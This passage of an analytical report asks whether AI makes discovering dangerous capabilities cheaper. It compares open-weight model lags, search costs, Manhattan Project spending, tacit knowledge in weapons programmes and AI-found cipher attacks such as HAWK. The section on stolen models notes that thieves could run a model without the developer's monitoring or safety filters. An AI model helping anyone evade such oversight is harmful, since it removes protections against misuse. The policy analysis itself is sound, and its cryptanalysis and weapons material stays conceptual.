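| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese model | 93 days |
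| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American model | 177 days |

The lag has been fairly short on every measure, but it has no clear trend. It grew slightly on Epoch's index and shrank on AISI's cyber tests. It also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of judging furniture assembly from photographs. Between releases, the lag grows daily. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

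AISI's range comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, since it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that nobody can infer the lag in other fields from these results, so they can't be applied directly to cryptanalysis or weapons design.

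A model can be only slightly behind in general ability but far behind in a dangerous skill. On Raschka's index, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind when its parameters came out. But a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that it was far worse at hacking than the best models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

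It is still unclear whether a weaker model's success rate on hard problems is low or zero. If the 41 flaws were equally difficult, a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all of them about one time in twenty, yet that rate would be enough for an attacker with hundreds of targets. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed model succeeded six or seven times. If those rates are right, someone using Kimi K3 would need about ten runs per success instead of one and a half, so the weaker model would be cheaper per success only if each run cost less than about a sixth as much. One success in ten is weak evidence for any estimate, but it shows that a model far behind the strongest can still sometimes complete the whole task.

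### What the same search costs later

Waiting also makes a search cheaper. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, but the price per completed task is more useful to someone planning a search, because cheap tokens save little if a model needs many more of them or usually fails.

AISI's figures show how far the two can differ. At developers' list prices, 100 million tokens in the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the prices per task were:

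| Closed model | Price per task | Open-weight model | Price per task | Times cheaper per task | Times cheaper per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 | 71 |

The two columns on the right come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but GLM-5.2's savings per task were larger than expected from its token price, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's were smaller. The open-weight models came out four and five months after the closed ones, and savings as different as 2.5-fold and 45-fold over such similar periods don't establish a trend. The savings figures also exclude every task on which the cheaper model sometimes failed, and those tasks would surely include a discovery that experts have missed.

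Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. If the price of research fell at the same rate, a search that costs $100,000 today, about what Anthropic spent on model usage for HAWK, would cost $10,000 to $20,000 after a year and $1,000 to $4,000 after two. If one such project in five succeeds, the average price of a success would fall from $500,000 to between $5,000 and $20,000 in two years. Even a four-month wait for an open-weight model would roughly halve the price of the search.

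Those figures cover only the model's work. If human checking added $30,000, an invented figure, the total would fall from $130,000 to between $31,000 and $34,000 after two years.

Research prices may well not follow the benchmark trend. Benchmark questions stay the same from year to year, so developers can train small, cheap models on similar ones, but a discovery is by definition missing from the training data. Most benchmark tasks are also short and easy to score, whereas the HAWK search ran for 60 hours. AISI's results suggest that open-weight models may fall further behind on long tasks.

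The trend also describes only the price of tasks that a cheap model can already do. If a cheap model has a hit rate of zero on a problem, lower token prices don't help it find a solution. The price of solving the problem may then stay high for a long time and drop suddenly when a cheap model becomes good enough. A group that budgeted for a smooth tenfold fall could find the search still impossible after two years, or affordable after six months.

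### What the leaders can still keep

Those who think the leader keeps its advantage can reply that these lags compare only publicly available models. Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of four months is an actual lag of seven.

On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the area of mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards. The main result was a method that in theory solves some of the problems those standards rely on. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that the company couldn't turn the method into a practical attack. Anthropic had used unreleased models, so no outside group could have paid to run the same search.

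Yet the result also suggests that expertise may not keep the leader ahead for long. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* quotes Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptography researcher who reviewed the work before publication, as saying it "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude". If he is right, a less expert group with a comparable model might be able to do something similar, though it may still need an expert to choose the problem and recognise a good answer.

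The true lag is even harder to measure when companies hold models back. *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Pausing releases shortens the published lag, because open-weight developers keep catching up with the last public model, but it leaves the company's private lead unchanged. That lead also shrinks if the company pauses training, unless rivals stop too.

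Leaders can also run far larger searches, but this gives them only a limited advantage if everyone has the same model, because extra copies tend to fail on the same problems. In the earlier blind-spot example, a leader that makes 1,000 attempts on a random problem has a 10% chance of success, while a small group that makes 100 attempts has a 6.3% chance for a tenth of the money. The leader's budget helps much more if it pays for a different and better model, or for searches on many problems at once.

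Whoever searches first can make the easiest discoveries, but whether that leaves fewer for followers depends on what the leader does with them. If a company reports a flaw and the designers fix it, a follower who runs the same search a few months later finds nothing. If a government finds the flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw remains, and the government's head start may last only until followers have a model good enough to find it too.

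Some leading groups may also choose not to search for flaws. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Such restraint avoids creating a dangerous result, but it leaves any easily found flaws for the next group with a comparable model.

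### Stolen models and restricted access

A weaker state could steal an advanced model instead of waiting for its capabilities to spread. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of the most capable models. Thieves could run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring or its filters for dangerous requests, because both depend on the developer controlling access. Unreleased models are the most valuable target because they contain advances the developer has kept private as well as those in its public models.

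Stolen parameters are only part of a research programme, though. Large models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and at one byte each they would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds. A state or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent enough chips, but a few people with ordinary computers could not. The thief also gets only one model, which open-weight releases may match within months, so a state would have to keep stealing to stay level with the leader.

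A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the better model's outputs. This is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests such copying could explain why Kimi K3 is so much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a rival could collect many ordinary programming answers but few examples of sophisticated hacking.

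If that explanation is correct, restricted access can lengthen the lag where the danger is greatest. The evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot AI may simply have put less effort into hacking skills. Such filters would also be harder to apply to cryptanalysis, because a proposed cipher's designers and someone hoping to exploit it would both ask the model to find its weaknesses. A developer could admit only approved researchers, but a longer lag makes the model more valuable to steal. If open-weight models are four months behind, stealing a public closed model saves a state about four months, but stealing a restricted model would save two years if the restrictions stretched the lag that far.

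## The case that testing, know-how and production still set the cost

A group that waits for a good open-weight model, or steals a better one, still has to build whatever the model designs. On the third view of who gains, most of the money goes into building, so cheaper ideas barely change the price of most weapons. The atomic bomb is a good test of this view because it is the best-known case of a scientific discovery that became a weapon, and its spending records are public.

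### What the Manhattan Project paid for

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes its figures from the official history. The United States spent $1.89 billion on the project through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

| Item | Cost (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 | 20.6% |
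| Special materials, mostly raw uranium | $103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | $74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | $70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1.4% |

If the design work at Los Alamos had been free, the Manhattan Project would have cost only 4% less. Including the separate research budget and the research laboratory at Oak Ridge raises the possible saving to 9%. Los Alamos also did practical work such as purifying plutonium, so 4% is a generous estimate of what the design ideas cost.

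Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. He thinks this explains why Germany never came close to building a bomb. Its physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but it never began the huge industrial programme required.

Some of the spending recorded as production also paid for search, though. Nobody knew at the start which method would yield enough material for a bomb, so the United States pursued several at once, building three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, reactors to make plutonium, and heavy water plants as a back-up. If the planners had known that a plutonium bomb would work, they could have skipped the enrichment and heavy water plants, which cost $1.03 billion, or 55% of the total. If research had also been free, they would have paid between 30% and 38% of the original bill,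 depending on how much of Oak Ridge's shared utilities they still needed.

Knowing which factory to build would therefore have saved about 14 times as much as free design work. But it's hard to see how anyone could have worked that out by reasoning alone. The physicists discovered only in 1944 that plutonium from reactors emitted many more neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied earlier (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They had to abandon their planned plutonium bomb and develop a much harder design.

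Later states already knew what had worked, so they didn't have to pay to find out. The Soviet Union, for example, could safely concentrate on plutonium first. AI can't save that money again for a state's first atomic bomb, but it might save a lot on a new type of weapon if it could reliably identify which of several expensive prototypes to build.

### What the documents leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) gives an example from the 1930s, when physicists began building cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator. The inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, but other laboratories often couldn't get one working until they hired somebody who had built one there.

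*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known argument that nuclear weapons depend on skills that documents alone don't convey. If documents were enough, a country with the right materials and a good description of a bomb should be able to build one easily. The two sociologists looked for evidence against this in the Manhattan Project, in interviews with American weapons designers, and in the experience of other countries.

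The basic idea of the atomic bomb was in place by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. The first plan for the laboratory had allowed for 43 people, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from the decision to purify plutonium there, but much of it came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be easy.

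Computers didn't remove the need for experience. By the late 1980s American nuclear weapon designers used programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs still left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if a test's yield came within 25% of it. A new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook.

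These designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, since they were defending nuclear testing against a proposed ban. They also worked on compact, highly refined weapons, and a crude bomb leaves far more room for error. The record of other countries therefore matters, because it doesn't depend on what the designers said.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | What it had from an earlier programme |
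|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design or experienced designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet equipment and training, but little help with design |

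Even with the stolen description, Soviet scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. The head of their design laboratory asked for 70 people, which his superiors thought excessive, but he needed many times that number. In 1944 the British planned for fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

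But the table is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears. Britain had people with hands-on experience and France didn't, yet both took five years. This suggests that experience wasn't the main obstacle, though the two countries also had different resources and priorities. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, every country in the table had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken.

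The closest thing to a test of design skill alone is the early work of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its staff could use American uranium and plutonium and read the Los Alamos documents. Its first two bombs failed, and the first left the test tower standing. However, Livermore had chosen an unusual design instead of copying a proven one. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which suggests that a careful team without experienced designers can eventually build a working bomb.

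This record fits well with Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but makes early failures more likely and the whole effort slower and more expensive.

### Why biological weapons programmes disappointed their owners

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) argues that the results of biological weapons programmes have rarely matched the money spent on them, even though these weapons need no enrichment plants and so might seem much easier for a small group to develop. The book draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and on research into the programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

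The United States worked on biological weapons for almost three decades, with a complete system for research, production and testing, yet never produced one that met its military's needs. The far larger Soviet programme also fell short of its goals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the trouble to the living organisms themselves, which change and are sensitive to small differences in handling, so a method that works for one team may fail for another. Both superpowers suffered long delays when they moved work between sites, and Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

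Management made things worse in the Iraqi and South African programmes. They chose people for loyalty instead of skill, and secrecy made it hard for scientists to learn from one another. A small group can't easily avoid these problems, because it has to hide from the police and can recruit only people it trusts.

Published research can also make a result look easier to reproduce than it is. In 2012 many people feared that terrorists would copy a bird flu experiment from an eight-page article. The experiment had taken ten years to prepare and another four to carry out, and it depended on the combined experience of a large team.

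In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans praises the book under review but objects that it never defines a successful weapon. The definition matters a great deal because armies want weapons that hit a chosen target, act predictably and spare their own troops, while someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of that. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book describes the Soviet Union as still struggling to perfect an anthrax weapon years later. Hymans also doubts that the South African programme failed, since its main task was to make assassination weapons, and death squads used them extensively.

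The programmes' poor results are therefore good evidence that a reliable battlefield weapon is expensive. They are weaker evidence about the cost of an indiscriminate attack, although Aum Shinrikyo's failure is some reason to think that this is difficult too.

### From a working weapon to military power

A state that has built a working weapon still has to organise its forces around it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads according to how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Suicide bombing is cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't adopt it, partly, Horowitz argues, because changing how they operated would have been hard. This suggests that a cheap design won't help an army that is unwilling to reorganise.

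*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. Germany matched Britain's new battleships fairly quickly before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters even with cyber espionage. The paper attributes this to the growing complexity of weapons, which means a copier now needs much of the original maker's industrial experience. For example, a stolen blueprint for a jet engine doesn't provide the skill to manufacture its turbine blades. If the paper is right, an AI that produced an equally good blueprint wouldn't provide that skill either.

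Two other works extend the argument from weapons to whole economies. Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that countries gain more from spreading a major technology through many industries, which takes a broad supply of trained engineers, than from inventing it first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly because people and institutions take time to change. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

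These are good reasons to doubt that a discovery quickly changes the balance between large states. They apply less well to a single intelligence agency or weapons laboratory, which can adopt a new tool long before the rest of the economy does. They also have little bearing on a group that wants to use a capability only once.

### When the idea is most of the weapon

Cryptanalysis is very different from these cases. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find an attack on a cipher and $1,000 in computing to carry it out. If AI makes the search a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $101,000 to $2,000. The same improvement at Los Alamos would have left 96% of the Manhattan Project's cost in place.

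An attack on a cipher is also far easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build its own. Someone who steals a working attack program can run it the same day, because the program contains every step.

This holds only for attacks that are practical to run, and the attack on weakened AES is not. A spy agency must also intercept messages before it can decrypt them. Many states already do this, so interception adds little to their cost of a new attack, but a small group might have to build that ability from scratch.

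### How AI might lower the other costs

There are several reasons to think AI could change the costs of know-how and production, though supporters of the third view tend to assume it does not.

AI could pass on some tacit knowledge by coaching. A beginner could show a model a photograph of a failed weld, ask what went wrong and try again. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes skills that experts could put into words if someone worked alongside them from skills they can't explain at all. Coaching might work fairly well for the skills experts could explain. It would be especially useful to a secret programme, which can't freely consult outside specialists.

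AI coaching may not supply tacit knowledge, because models learn largely from written material, which leaves it out. Even good human coaching has limits. Britain's Los Alamos veterans still had to work out many manufacturing steps again. Controlled trials can help settle how much AI coaching changes. Know-how is becoming a much weaker barrier if beginners with an AI coach complete long, unfamiliar laboratory procedures almost as often as experienced staff do, but the barrier remains if they keep failing at the same hands-on steps as beginners who have only documents.

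Automation could make some skills unnecessary. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only for a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. AI could speed up this shift by running robots that carry out experiments and adjust the method after each failure.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows why buying equipment may not be enough. Iraq bought advanced furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and had plenty of computing power, but after about fifteen years of work it still had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 was one reason, but inspectors also found that it lacked skilled people. Automation may not fill that gap, because companies usually automate a procedure once many customers want it, which is unlikely for the unusual steps in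 making a new weapon. A robotic laboratory would be strong evidence for the automation argument if it could make a new written procedure work without experienced staff, and if this could then be repeated at a second site. If every new procedure still needs specialists on hand for months, automation has mostly shifted the skilled work from laboratory staff to the people who maintain the robots.

The most serious objection is that AI might find a design that avoids the expensive step, which would change the costs that the share formula holds fixed. A method that halved the cost of Oak Ridge and Hanford would have saved 42% of the Manhattan Project's bill, more than ten times the 4% saved if design work at Los Alamos had been free. Gas centrifuges, for example, later made uranium enrichment much cheaper. So the 4% figure limits only the savings on bomb design, and better ideas could save more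 elsewhere in the project.

A group that stole enough uranium or plutonium would also avoid the cost of producing it. Without production, research would make up about 79% of the remaining costs in the Manhattan Project's accounts, so AI help would matter far more. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a group with stolen material could make a crude bomb from readily available parts. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment, which said the group would need people with experience in several specialised fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nobody can rule out the easier route, which makes guarding the material more important than guarding the ideas.

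People who doubt that cheaper discovery matters much for new weapons can reply that a cheaper design on paper must still pass testing, and that a new process brings its own practical problems. The price of finished weapons will test this argument. If a developer uses AI to build and test a weapon that performs as well as an existing one at a tenth of the total cost, production no longer limits the effect of cheaper discovery in that field. If designs keep getting cheaper while finished weapons cost about the same, search was always a small part of the cost.

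## Cryptanalysis: what AI search has found and what it cost

Developing an attack on a cipher requires no factory, and a computer can check a practical attack by running it, so if AI beats teams of experts on cost anywhere, it should do so here. The results Anthropic published in 2026 are the best evidence so far. They range from an attack that finishes in hours to one that would take more than 10^300 steps, and the work needed to check them also varied widely.

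### Ciphers, signatures and lattices

In symmetric cryptography, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. AES and similar ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same operation, called a round, several times. AES-128, the version with the shortest key, has 10 rounds. Full ciphers are usually too hard to attack, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to test new techniques and estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Breaking seven rounds of AES wouldn't let anyone read messages encrypted with the full cipher.

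Public-key cryptography lets people who have never shared a secret protect their messages. It also lets someone sign a message with a private key, producing a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. Anyone who works out the private key can forge signatures. The security depends on a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, hard in reverse. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common public-key systems, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent the past decade choosing post-quantum replacements.

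Many of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper, but in several hundred dimensions nobody knows a fast way to do it without an especially convenient description of the grid. That description can serve as the private key. Patton and Schwabe (2025) say in *Prepping for post-quantum* that the main drawback is the amount of data two computers must exchange. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a standard lattice scheme and 64 bytes with the older method. Designers limit the amount of data by using structured lattices, whose regular pattern allows a shorter description but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

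### What human experts had managed

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptanalysis as limited so far to a small community of experts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thinks even RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, has had too little scrutiny for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

In 2022, two experts, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE, a scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition. Their attack ran in under an hour on one ordinary computer. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* traces the attack to a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997 without cryptography in mind. The theorem had been public for 25 years, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing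 that it applied.

The cost of that discovery depends on whose time you count. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist, $100,000 pays two people for three months. If Castryck and Decru needed less time than that, their work cost less than either of Anthropic's two main projects. But a government that wanted SIKE broken couldn't have known which two people to hire. If 20 specialists had each spent two months on SIKE over the years (invented figures), the one success would have cost about $670,000. A fair comparison has to include failed attempts by both people and AI.

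### HAWK

An attacker on HAWK sees two lattices that are the same grid in different positions. The attacker has to find the hidden transformation that maps one onto the other, which amounts to finding the private key.

The new attack uses an automorphism, a way of moving a lattice onto itself so that every point lands on a lattice point. A quarter turn of a square grid is one example. The Hacker News (2026) credits the groundwork to the researchers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had proved that anyone who could efficiently find an automorphism of HAWK's lattice beyond the obvious ones could use it against the scheme. They left open whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's model found one in a search that started from their published work, which had already shown what to look for.

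The automorphism lets the attacker work in a much smaller lattice. According to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), the attack on a version of HAWK with size *n* reduces to repeatedly finding the shortest step between points in a lattice of at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. That limit is 129 dimensions for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, and the attack recovers a key in a few hours.

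The larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting the key strength in half, which slightly overstates the loss for HAWK-256, where security falls from 64 bits to 38, or by 41%. The company says users would need keys twice as long to restore the original security.

Longer keys would have removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it from the NIST process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack is real.

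Anthropic ran the search with a team of AI agents, copies of the model that each worked on a task and exchanged messages. The agents reviewed published papers, tried out ideas with mathematical software, and wrote code to test the finished attack end to end. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. This person mostly acted as a project manager, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas.

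Two agents investigated the decisive idea. One wrongly dropped it as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. Having a second agent helped, which is a small piece of evidence that copies of one model don't always fail together.

### Weakened versions of AES and LEA

The attack on seven-round AES improves the known meet-in-the-middle method, in which the attacker calculates a huge table of intermediate values in advance and then looks for a match. This saves time but uses a lot of memory. At one stage, earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Anthropic's model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model also found ways to speed up other steps. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, depending on how running time is measured.

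Even so, the attacker must first get the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the secret key. At a billion messages a second, that would take 1.3 million billion years. The calculation that follows takes about 2^89 operations, as Green points out in Cryptography Engineering. If each encrypted message counts as one operation, the improvement lowered the total by only about 1%, because the messages already made up almost all of it. By the same crude count, the total for a 2016 attack that Fluri and colleagues list is still about 50 times smaller, at 2^97 messages and 2^99 operations. Cryptographers count messages and operations separately because they want to learn which techniques work, and by that standard the result is a real but modest advance.

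The search needed little supervision. Once a researcher had persuaded the model to look for new ideas, it worked on the seven-round problem for three days with only three substantive prompts, each telling it to keep pursuing something hard and original. It produced a billion tokens of output, or roughly 750 million words, which would take one person about 25 years to read full-time.

Anthropic's attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has received less attention but may be the more impressive result on a symmetric cipher. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, far more than anyone could collect. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about a billion, and takes from under an hour to a few hours on a desktop computer. A researcher can easily check it by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The other 11 rounds still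 protect the full cipher, and Anthropic had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others.

The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. It improved existing attacks on three other well-known algorithms, including SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten.

### The bill

The $100,000 for each of the two main results covers only the use of the model. One researcher also worked with the model for about a week on HAWK. For AES, people at Anthropic spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the attack and writing the paper. At $200,000 a year, an hour of a researcher's time costs about $100. If the HAWK week took 40 hours and the AES work 400, the totals are:

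| Result | Model usage | People's time | Total | Total if the model costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | $100,000 | $4,000 | $104,000 | $14,000 |
| Seven-round AES | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |

A tenfold fall in the price of running the model would cut the cost of the HAWK attack by 87%, but that of the AES attack by only 64%. After a hundredfold fall, an attack like HAWK would cost about $5,000 and one like AES about $41,000, nearly all of it to pay for people's work. An expert could presumably check the AES attack faster than someone who first has to learn the subject, but experts are scarce.

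The table leaves out several costs. Anthropic hasn't said how many other projects failed. For AES, someone also had to build the software the model worked in. Training the model cost far more than running it. The price of using a model presumably includes a share of its training cost, but Anthropic had not put this one on general sale. The agents also read decades of published research for free.

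The $104,000 would pay for about six months of one specialist's work. The cryptographers who reviewed HAWK over two years probably spent more time than that on it between them, so the AI search probably cost less than the human review that missed the flaw. But it may not have cost less than hiring a good specialist, who might have answered van Gent and Pulles's open question in a few months for the same money.

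AI has a clearer advantage in speed. Finding the HAWK attack took 60 hours. A government with enough money could run a hundred such searches at once, but it would struggle to find a hundred lattice specialists.

### How often the search succeeds

CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that Anthropic helped to create, gives a better idea of how often AI finds an attack than a few published successes can. Most of the tasks are schemes that lost in one of four NIST competitions. An AI agent receives the scheme's source code and must write a program to break the scheme, while a separate computer process holds the secrets. The benchmark then runs the program again with new secrets. Where a guess would be right half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries.

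People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues could find none, so they tested each at full strength and in three weakened versions. Each model had two tries at each task.

| Model | Known breaks (of 49) | Full-strength schemes without a fast known attack | Hardest weakened versions | Schemes broken in any version (of 142) |
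|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 65% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 8.9% | 16.9% | 61 |

Together, the models broke 14 of the full-strength schemes, but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design itself. Ten exploited programming errors in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

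One flaw was in SpoC, a cipher that also protects messages against tampering. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. An attacker who makes two requests, one of them with an empty message, can therefore work out the internal state and run the cipher backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. The other flaw was in KINDI, whose designers had published a proof that they could safely leave out a standard check. Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof.

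Both schemes had left the competition years earlier, so most cryptographers had little reason to keep studying them. Such neglected targets become worth examining when attempts are cheap. Anthropic expects more such discoveries among the many ciphers that are in use but have received little scrutiny.

None of the models broke SIKE, even though Castryck and Decru published an attack on it in 2022. Fluri and colleagues found that, on such tasks, the models could identify the right attack more easily than they could implement it in the time allowed. Across the benchmark, models usually failed because they ran out of time. Finding the idea was therefore only part of the work, even in a field with no physical production.

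The scores also give some evidence on whether a weaker model's hit rate on hard problems is low or zero. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, broke many schemes, but never one that all the others had missed. On the hardest weakened versions, it found a genuine mathematical attack on about one scheme, while Mythos 5 found one on about eight. Two tries per task are too few to distinguish a low rate from zero, because a model with a 10% chance per try fails both times 81% of the time. A small group with an open-weight model can therefore expect to break some neglected schemes, but it would be at a serious disadvantage against a specific hard target.

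The models may have remembered some of the published attacks instead of working them out. As a check, the benchmark includes AIMer, a South Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an attack on its main component in May 2026, after the models' training data reportedly ended. Several models still found attacks when given plenty of data about the secret, but none found the more powerful published method. Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, though other researchers can rerun the tests.

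### The lattice papers

Anthropic's November papers concern lattice schemes already in use. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM, a standard with which two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. Both use structured lattices. The algorithm is faster than earlier ones once the problem is large enough. According to Root.cz, its running time is quasi-polynomial if the schemes grow in a particular way, which means it increases far more slowly than an exponential one.

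An algorithm can have this property and still be useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* operations and a new quasi-polynomial attack takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²).

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack is overwhelmingly better at the largest size and hopeless at the smallest, where anyone would actually use the scheme.

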